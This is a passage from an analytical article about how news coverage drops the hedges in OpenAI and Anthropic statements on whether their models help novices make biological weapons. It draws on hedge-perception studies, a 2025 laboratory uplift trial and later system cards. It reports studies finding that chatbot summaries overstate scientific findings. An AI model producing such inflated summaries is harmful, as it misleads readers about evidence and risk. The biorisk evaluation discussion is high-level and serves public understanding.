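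The more important objection is that lawmakers must choose between measures, and the right choice depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that really could help novices make a known weapon would cause a loss of 100 units. Screening DNA orders costs 1 unit and prevents half of the loss, while pausing AI development costs 30 units and prevents 90% of it.

| | Screening | Pause |
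|---|---|---|
| Net benefit if the chance of the danger is 10% | 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 | 0.1 × 90 − 30 = −21 |
| Net benefit if the danger is certain | 50 − 1 = 49 | 90 − 30 = 60 |

A legislator who believes that the model "can help novices make bioweapons" will choose the pause. One who hears that the developer can't rule it out, and takes that to mean a chance of about 10%, will choose screening and consider the pause a serious mistake. In this example, the pause is the better choice only if the chance is above 72.5%. Both legislators are acting before there is proof, and they disagree because only one of them heard the hedge.

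The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss were 1,000 units instead of 100, a 10% chance would give the same net benefits as certainty in the table, 49 for screening and 60 for the pause. Someone who expects AI to threaten most of humanity can therefore support a pause while accepting that the evidence is uncertain, and removing the hedge doesn't strengthen their argument. Someone who has in mind an attack on the scale of past terrorism will reach a different conclusion from the same probability. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst who testified beside Clark and Beall, gave more weight to the drawbacks of caution, and warned that the United States could lose to China if "we take counsel of our fears" and slow down.

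The signatories of the June letter avoided most of this dispute by asking for a modest measure that they thought worth taking whatever AI turns out to be capable of. They could write "genuinely mixed" and still call the need urgent. Sanders and Casar were asking for something much more demanding, and their argument depended almost entirely on the probability and size of the harm. Anthropic's report could not supply either figure. It described five sets of blocked accounts and some clerical help, and the company did not know what the scientists intended.

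## What experiments show about lost hedges and headlines

Psychologists have studied how hedges get lost or misread in health news, climate forecasts and everyday speech. None of them tested AI system cards or a developer's precautionary classification, so their results apply to OpenAI and Anthropic only by analogy, and some apply more closely than others.

### University press releases and health news

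The best-known study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article in one of three ways: giving more direct advice, making a firmer causal claim from a study that had found only a correlation, or applying results from animals or cells to people. For example, "can increase cancer risk" counted as a firmer claim than "might increase cancer risk", and "increases cancer risk" as firmer still.

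Between 33% and 40% of the press releases contained exaggeration, depending on the type of exaggeration. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that contained exaggeration in each study.

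| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release did not exaggerate | 2011, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not exaggerate | 2014–15, release exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 17% | 58% | 60% | 49% |
| Firmer causal claim | 18% | 81% | 16% | 82% |
| Animal results applied to people | 10% | 86% | 9% | 72% |

The results for causal claims and animal research held up, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues think exaggerated advice is hard to define. If a study links chocolate to better health and a press officer adds a warning not to overindulge, the warning counts as an exaggeration under the coding.

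The study by Sumner and colleagues can't prove that journalists copy their exaggerations from press offices, because the researchers did not decide which releases would exaggerate. A press officer and a journalist may each read a journal article with a striking result and a vague discussion section, and overstate it in the same way without either copying the other. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged this, but answered that other research suggests press releases are the main source of science news.

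Even if journalists do copy press releases, press offices are not responsible for every exaggeration. In the 2011 sample, 92 stories about correlations followed a release that exaggerated, and 81% of them (about 75) exaggerated too. Another 169 followed a release that did not exaggerate, and 18% of those (about 30) did. So nearly three in ten of the exaggerations first appeared in the news.

Exaggerating didn't clearly get universities more coverage. In 2011, 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims got into the news, against 50% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, though the samples were too small to rule out a real advantage. But Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. They also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose between press releases that differed only in how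 strong the claim was and whether there was a caveat. Neither affected the trainees' choices, which the trainees mostly explained by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

### Where a hedge has to be to survive

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether press releases cause exaggeration by randomly assigning 312 releases from nine British press offices to four groups. For one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, using "may" or "might" when a study had found only a correlation. For another, they suggested adding a sentence about what the study could show, such as a warning that it could not establish that wine had caused extra cancers. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received only an irrelevant word change. The press offices were free to refuse the suggestions.

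News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested matching claims and 52% when they had not. The effect was small, partly because many press offices were already writing cautiously without prompting. Among the final press releases on observational studies, 76% of headlines were suitably cautious where the researchers had suggested it and 70% where they had not, which left little room for the news to differ. The improvement came entirely from the group that had a second change as well as the matching claims. With the matching claims alone, 49% of news headlines matched the evidence, slightly below the control group's 52%.

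The differences are larger when releases are grouped by what they said on publication, but this grouping is not randomised, so the wording of the releases may not be what caused them. For observational studies, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim when the release did, compared with 34% when it did not. Only 20% included an explicit caveat when the release had one, and about 1% did when it had none.

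Reporters therefore seem much more likely to keep a cautious word inside the main claim than a caveat in a separate sentence. The comparison is rough, since reporters often add "may" on their own. But Semafor's item on ChatGPT agent fits the pattern, because it kept the verb "treating" and cut OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence. A developer could probably preserve its hedge better by putting it in the same clause as the classification, as Axios did when it wrote that OpenAI was "proceeding as if" GPT-5 ranked high.

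Caveats did not seem to reduce news coverage. Press releases with a caveat got into the news more often than those without one (66% against 52%), although press offices may have been more willing to add caveats to stories they already expected to do well.

Press offices can also improve without a trial. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of releases overstating a correlation fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, after publicity about the original study. The fall may have been chance, and the rate in 2011 was 19%. They also calculated that if about 70% of overstated releases and 15% of the others lead to overstated stories, the share of overstated stories should drop only from 30% to 22%. Even if no releases were overstated, 15% of stories still would be.

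### What people mean by "can"

Some hedges are lost even when everyone quotes accurately. In *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), people saw test results for products and wrote natural sentences about them. When laptop batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range, often with "up to". In another experiment, people understood even the "can" sentences as describing something probable.

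Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, describe earlier work in which people saw a range of sea level forecasts and chose a rise of 45 centimetres as "possible", although it had a frequency of only 10%. The same people then put its chance at 50%, so the hedged wording did not stop them from overestimating it. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found that people also chose extreme values and overestimated their likelihood when the wording was "could", "may" or "possible", in both Norwegian and English.

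Speakers do not always prefer extreme outcomes. When Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British people choose both the probability word and the number, only about 15% of their sentences described extreme outcomes, and most described the middle of the range. But people still overestimated the chance of the outcome they had picked, so listeners' tendency to overestimate seems more general than speakers' tendency to choose extremes.

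OpenAI's sentence that o1 "can help experts" with planning could have been misread in this way. Developers testing for danger deliberately look for the top of the range. Suppose 100 biologists use a model and ten of them get serious help. The developer can truthfully write that the model can help experts, but a reader who responds like the people in the sea-level study will think that about half of the biologists would benefit.

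The analogy is imperfect because the experiments were about quantities that vary, such as hours or centimetres, while "can" also describes abilities, as in "she can swim". If OpenAI meant "can" in that sense, its sentence stated a finding and contained no hedge for a reader to miss.

Readers also notice some changes of wording more easily than others. According to Bratton and colleagues (2020), earlier experiments found that people consistently rank "can cause" and "causes" above phrases like "may cause", "might cause" and "is linked to", but do not agree on any order among the weaker phrases. Similarly, in a larger quiz on probability phrases reported in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than 5,000 people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" meant the higher chance.

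A journalist who changes "might" to "could" does little harm, but changing "could" to "can" matters. IBTimes UK therefore made a bigger change than it seems when it replaced Barak's "could narrow" with "are now capable of bridging."

### "Cannot rule out" and "no definitive evidence"

None of these experiments tested the phrase "cannot rule out", but one line of research suggests how readers might take it. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career, Teigen (2025) described two forecasters, one who said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 and another who said it was not quite certain. Two-thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. When he told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

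Teigen's explanation is that such phrases direct attention as well as indicating a probability. "Possible" directs it to the event happening, and "not certain" to the event not happening. He tests a phrase by asking people to continue a sentence after "because". They finish "it is possible that prices will go up, because" with reasons for a rise, and "it is not quite certain that prices will go up, because" with reasons against one.

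The same test works on the developers' two main hedges. "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices, because" seems to lead into signs of danger, such as rising test scores. "We do not have definitive evidence that the model helps novices, because" seems to lead into reasons for doubt, such as small trials or flawed plans. A company could honestly write either sentence about the same model on the same day. Anthropic chose the first for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI chose the second for ChatGPT agent, so the wording, rather than the test results, may have left readers more worried about Opus 4. Researchers could easily check this guess by giving two groups of readers one sentence each and asking for the probability that the model helps novices.

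Whether a hedge points toward or away from an outcome also affects decisions. Teigen reported that people will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping but not one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain", and that they tend to disregard risks that scientists call "unlikely". They give the same risk more attention when it is described as having a low probability.

### Readers who hear less than the writer meant

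The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines the probability words in its reports numerically. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers take these words as less extreme than the panel intends. When researchers rebuilt the scale from American readers' answers, one method put "likely" at 45% to 65%, entirely below the panel's range.

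This is good evidence that retelling doesn't always exaggerate qualified statements. But readers who interpret every probability word as closer to 50% than intended will underestimate a danger that scientists call very likely and overestimate one that they call very unlikely. The hedges in system cards mostly concern dangers that the developer has not established and may think improbable, so this tendency would make those dangers sound greater.

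*Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen, 2012) reports five experiments on products such as cosmetics and drugs. People were less discouraged by a statement that a product can have a harmful effect than by the matching statistic. So an AI developer that replaced "can" with a percentage in a safety report might alarm its readers more, even if the percentage was small.

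Some phrases have no settled meaning. In Kucharski's quiz, "realistic possibility" got the widest spread of answers of any phrase, although British intelligence analysts officially use it for a chance of 40% to 50%. Readers of the June 2026 letter on DNA screening probably interpreted its phrase "a real possibility" just as differently.

### Headlines above accurate articles

Adams and colleagues analysed headlines separately from the text because a journalist normally writes the article and a sub-editor, who is one step further from the press release, writes the headline. This may explain why Fortune wrote in a headline that ChatGPT agent "has the ability" to aid weapons development when the article reported that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. It is not publicly known who wrote that headline.

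Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that stressed a minor point over the article's main one without being plainly false. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, they concluded that such headlines "affect readers' memory for news articles". Even someone who reads an accurate article to the end may therefore misremember what it said if the headline was misleading.

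Fortune's headline had a different fault. It covered the article's main subject but stated it too firmly. Ecker and colleagues' experiment tested emphasis, so it supports the worry about Fortune's readers but doesn't settle it. An overconfident headline may even be harder to correct, because readers have to notice a difference of degree instead of a change of subject.

Other findings help explain why sub-editors write such headlines. Juanchich and colleagues found that people judge predictions of extreme outcomes more interesting but less useful than predictions of typical ones. Teigen reported that people trust a plain statement, such as "Jack has two cars", more than the same statement with "it is certain that" in front of it, perhaps because mentioning certainty suggests that somebody has doubts. A headline with no qualifier may therefore sound more like a fact than one that describes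 its claim as certain.

### Summaries written by chatbots

People can ask a chatbot to summarise a system card instead of reading all of it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and medical articles from ten models. They checked whether the summaries dropped a number or a "some" so that a result seemed to hold for a whole category, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

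Summaries by six of the ten models contained significantly more of these broad conclusions than the original abstracts did. Claude models had the lowest rates. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

For the full medical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. This ratio of odds does not mean that the models drew broad conclusions nearly five times as often. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, the ratio would imply that about 55% of the models' summaries did.

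Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than its source. More than half of the original abstracts contained a broad conclusion, which is not always a mistake, and they did not judge whether the evidence justified it. The newest model they used dates from early 2025, and today's models may do better or worse.

The kinds of change these experiments measured would matter a great deal for a system card. In Anthropic's uplift trial, a few contractors using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored higher on a written plan. "Claude Opus 4 helps people plan biological attacks" changes the past tense to the present, generalizes from a few contractors to people, and omits that the model had no safeguards. Coffey's newsletter headline about terrorists made the same changes.

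When the researchers told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the share of its medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65% to 80%. Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. But the researchers could only choose that setting through the interface that programmers use, and most people who ask a chatbot for a summary never see it.

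## Whether later evidence supported the stronger claims

Comparing a headline with its source doesn't show whether the headline's claim was true. A newspaper that drops a hedge can still turn out to be right. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain and a newspaper prints "Rain tomorrow", it has misreported the forecast even if it rains. An outlet can also accurately report a poorly supported claim, as The Decoder did when it repeated OpenAI's denial that o1 helped non-experts.

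The claim that AI can help people make bioweapons is too vague to test, since a library can help too. The developers' thresholds contain a more specific claim, that a model without its safeguards would give people with basic training much more help with a known threat than the internet does. When the 2025 headlines appeared, nobody had published a large test of that claim in a real laboratory.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

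From late June to late August 2025, while OpenAI was launching ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience took part in such a test in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, had criticised OpenAI's reliance on multiple-choice tests in the o1 card.

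The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, all without the classifiers that block dangerous answers.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

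| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' assumption when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Core tasks, result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) | 0.8 |
| Growing cells, result | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |

Almost nobody in either group finished the core tasks, and the group with AI did no better. With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have detected the effect 73% of the time.

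After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that AI probably helps, but the interval includes both a slightly lower chance of success and one more than two and a half times as high.

For the three core tasks together, beginners with AI and the internet were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to finish as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Out of a thousand similar beginners, about 66 would finish with the internet alone and an estimated 87 or so with both, though the interval allows for anything from about 45 to 155 with both.

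AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where participants who had it succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further overall, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but they didn't finish more often. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

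### What the trial means for the 2025 statements

Neither developer has anything to retract. Anthropic had written that it could not rule out substantial help from Opus 4, and an interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't rule it out either. OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent, and this trial did not supply any. (The agent is not among the models the researchers describe.)

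The trial gives the headlines less support, though it does not refute them. Fortune's claim that ChatGPT agent "has the ability to aid" weapons development would be true in a weak sense if speeding up one laboratory skill counts as aid, but false if readers took it to mean that beginners could now do what they previously could not. Five beginners in the trial could already complete the core tasks without AI.

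Even a precise estimate would leave room for argument, because OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful" help and Anthropic's requires "significant" help, neither of which is defined by a number. The limit Anthropic set for its planning trial applied only to written plans. Opus 4 came close to it, scoring about 2.5 times as high as the control group, while the best laboratory estimate was about 1.4 times for a mixture of models. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is what one would expect if writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out.

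The trial may have underestimated the danger. Its participants were mostly undergraduates paid by the hour, with four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined group might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that more use would not have changed the outcome, because people who are struggling may also ask for more help.

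In other ways the trial was easier than reality. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. This probably raised the success rate in both groups. Its effect on the ratio between those rates is harder to guess, because a model might be especially useful, or especially useless, for the parts the trial left out.

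The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, helped fund the trial, and staff from both companies helped design it. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance. A finding of little uplift is convenient for the companies, but it is hard to see how they could have biased the result.

### Two opposite readings of weak evidence

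In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published research and concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". They linked policy attention to the issue to a "flurry of media reporting", often featuring the heads of think tanks and companies.

Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about chatbots depends on four studies. The largest had 100 participants, and none tested a model newer than Claude 3, which came out in early 2024. One study had no comparison with the internet. Two found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth, Anthropic's own test of Claude 3, reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues marked that result as unclear but dropped the caveat in their summary, writing that every study with an internet comparison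 had found a non-significant increase.

The assessment is also older than its publication date suggests, because it appeared in the first version of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024. The review does not cover Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 or OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, so it cannot show that headlines about those models were false. The paper noted that future models might differ. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author, later signed the June 2026 letter that called the evidence "genuinely mixed", a milder verdict than "not supported".

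Peppin and colleagues' more lasting argument is that information is only one early step of many in an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and skill. They knew of no experiment linking better information to success in the later steps. The laboratory trial was a first attempt to test part of that link, and its results showed a weak one.

Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion at the end of 2025. They held long conversations with three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus that causes disease. They concluded that models "are already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". This claim is as strong as any of the headlines. If it is correct, models had this ability at least a year before the newspapers reported it, and OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-4o's biological risk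 Low.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence consists of what the models wrote, and they did not test whether anyone could follow it. Hong and colleagues came closer to testing this with newer models, and found that most beginners still failed. Brent and McKelvey could reply that those beginners were students working half days, not the "motivated users" they had in mind.

The same trial gives some support to their doubts about whether unwritten skill is a barrier. Over half of the internet-only group, who had no AI, learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to require a teacher. This suggests that the barrier was lower for everyone than experts thought. That is a reason to worry about amateurs, but it is not evidence for the claim in the RAND paper's title that AI models *increase* the risk.

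Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison each side makes. Peppin and colleagues ask how much a model adds to what is already on the internet, while Brent and McKelvey mainly ask whether its guidance is good enough. Both can be right, because a model can give excellent guidance that a patient person could have found elsewhere. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern the help a model gives, so the first comparison is closer to what their labels mean.

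### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, came out on February 3, two weeks before the laboratory trial. According to its summary, reproduced on the blog Barnoldlaw (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

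This is one of the better retellings of the 2025 decisions. It mentions the uncertainty, the novices and the safeguards in a single sentence, and omits only that the threat was already known. The word "after" is slightly misleading in Anthropic's case, because the company had decided to use stronger safeguards on its next leading model before it had the final results. The press release, as carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, kept almost the same wording, so reporters who worked from it had the cautious version.

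The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said it was becoming "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". A year later, the same doubt applied to models already on sale. This does not mean anyone had shown that these models could enable large-scale harm, but it supports the developers' forecasts that their own doubts would soon grow.

Elsewhere the 2026 edition uses firmer language. ASIS International quotes its statement that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* instead cited its passage on the substantial uncertainty over how much real-world risk this adds. Each account gives only part of the assessment. The ASIS article also relays that the evidence is so thin partly because researchers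 who study AI help with weapons, or publish their findings, may break security laws or treaties.

### Firmer wording in 2026

Some of the developers' own statements became stronger. In the introduction to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 3, 2026), which covers a model for biology and drug research, OpenAI wrote that its biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" but fell below Critical. The statement about lacking definitive evidence, which OpenAI had used for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, no longer appears.

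In the biology section, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating this launch as High capability", as it had done for GPT-5.5. The introduction therefore gives as a result what the biology section describes as a decision. The six evaluations listed in that section all test the model by itself, on tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and none measures what a novice can do with its help. "Met our threshold" is firmer than "precautionary approach", but it still depends on OpenAI's judgement that high scores mean real help.

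By 2026 Anthropic was using two levels for these risks. CB-1 resembles the old CBRN-3 threshold, but excludes nuclear and radiological weapons. It covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a *new* chemical or biological weapon.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. On September 1, it wrote in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". It explained that such a model could give real help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, though it held this judgement with some uncertainty. A month later, on its website of public card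 summaries, Anthropic (2026) went back to the word "treat" for its newest models.

| Document | Help for people with basic training to make known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "Not yet determined"; could not clearly rule it out | Substantial help unlikely, even for experts |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Evaluations "met our threshold"; later, "treating this launch as" High | Below Critical |
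| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | "We treat the model as having" CB-1 | Does not cross CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | "Limited", with uncertainty | Not compared here |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | "We treat the model as having" CB-1 | Does not have CB-2 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026, summary | "We judge that the model has" CB-1 | Falls short of CB-2 |
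| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026, body | "May cross the CB-1 threshold" | Does not cross CB-2 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5, October 2026 | "We treat" it "as able to significantly help" | Does not reach CB-2 |

The September summary is the outlier, and the test results do not explain why. Biology experts who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5, and Anthropic called the findings from its expert exercises comparable. The summary also describes a lower threshold than the definition, which requires help with both making and deploying a weapon. Whoever condensed the section seems to have changed "treated as having" to "has" and attached the definition as an explanation. Nolan had done much the same with OpenAI's label in Fortune.

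Anthropic's stronger evidence in June was about experts. In a defensive exercise, teams of two used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours to design protection for a crop against an invented disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but this was only their judgment, because no team did the exercise without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better than those without.

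Anthropic also reported in June that its model gave "significant uplift" to "non-expert" users in a chemistry trial. The participants appear to have been chemists with doctorates, seven who used the model and three who did not, whom Anthropic counted as non-experts because they did not specialise in weapons. Even an accurate quotation of "non-expert" would lead most readers to picture someone quite different.

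*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR's outside assessment, points out how much Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion depends on exercises run with people. That dependence is a weakness if the panels are small, but automated tests have the drawback of leaving people out.

### Old headlines and new cards

If Fortune had reused its July 2025 headline in September 2026, saying that Anthropic "warns" that Mythos 5.1 "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", the headline would have been a fair report of Anthropic's summary. Nolan's explanation that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices would have needed little change beyond replacing "can" with "could". But the headline would again have been too strong given the text after the summary, which includes the phrases "difficult to say with full confidence" and "may cross".

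It would still leave out the safeguards. Anthropic offers the general public Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with blocks on dangerous biology, and gives only vetted users the looser version. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a more awkward case, because OpenAI trained it not to refuse advanced biology questions and did not add automatic blocking. It still refuses requests that would help turn biology into a weapon, and only organisations OpenAI has approved can use it. The headline "OpenAI says its biology model has reached its High level" would be accurate, but "ChatGPT can now help amateurs make bioweapons" would be wrong about both the product and its users.

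Firstpost's claim that a model "can create bioweapons" would still be wrong, since in 2026 Anthropic's experts were still finding errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Futurism's phrase "brand-new bioweapons" would contradict Anthropic's finding that none of its models had crossed CB-2.

In 2024 Sherwood News wrongly wrote that o1 would only help "really smart experts make novel biological threats". In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can likely accelerate well-resourced expert teams" in developing new weapons. Sherwood's sentence would have been a reasonable paraphrase of Anthropic's, except that it left out "likely" and the condition that the model had no safeguards.

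The later evidence doesn't show that the earlier headlines were true of the models they described. For example, a different model's abilities a year later don't support a claim about what ChatGPT agent could do in July 2025. The evidence gives more support to the forecasts, because they were about later models. OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that upcoming models would reach High, and within a year it announced a model whose evaluations had met the threshold, although OpenAI was judging its own prediction.

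Developers may not give the public a firm answer about whether their models help novices. Anthropic explains in its June and September cards that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. That is reasonable for a company deciding how to protect a product, since the answer would not change what it does. Journalists and lawmakers who want to know whether the models help novices would need another trial like the one in Cambridge, with the 2026 models and enough participants to detect a doubling.
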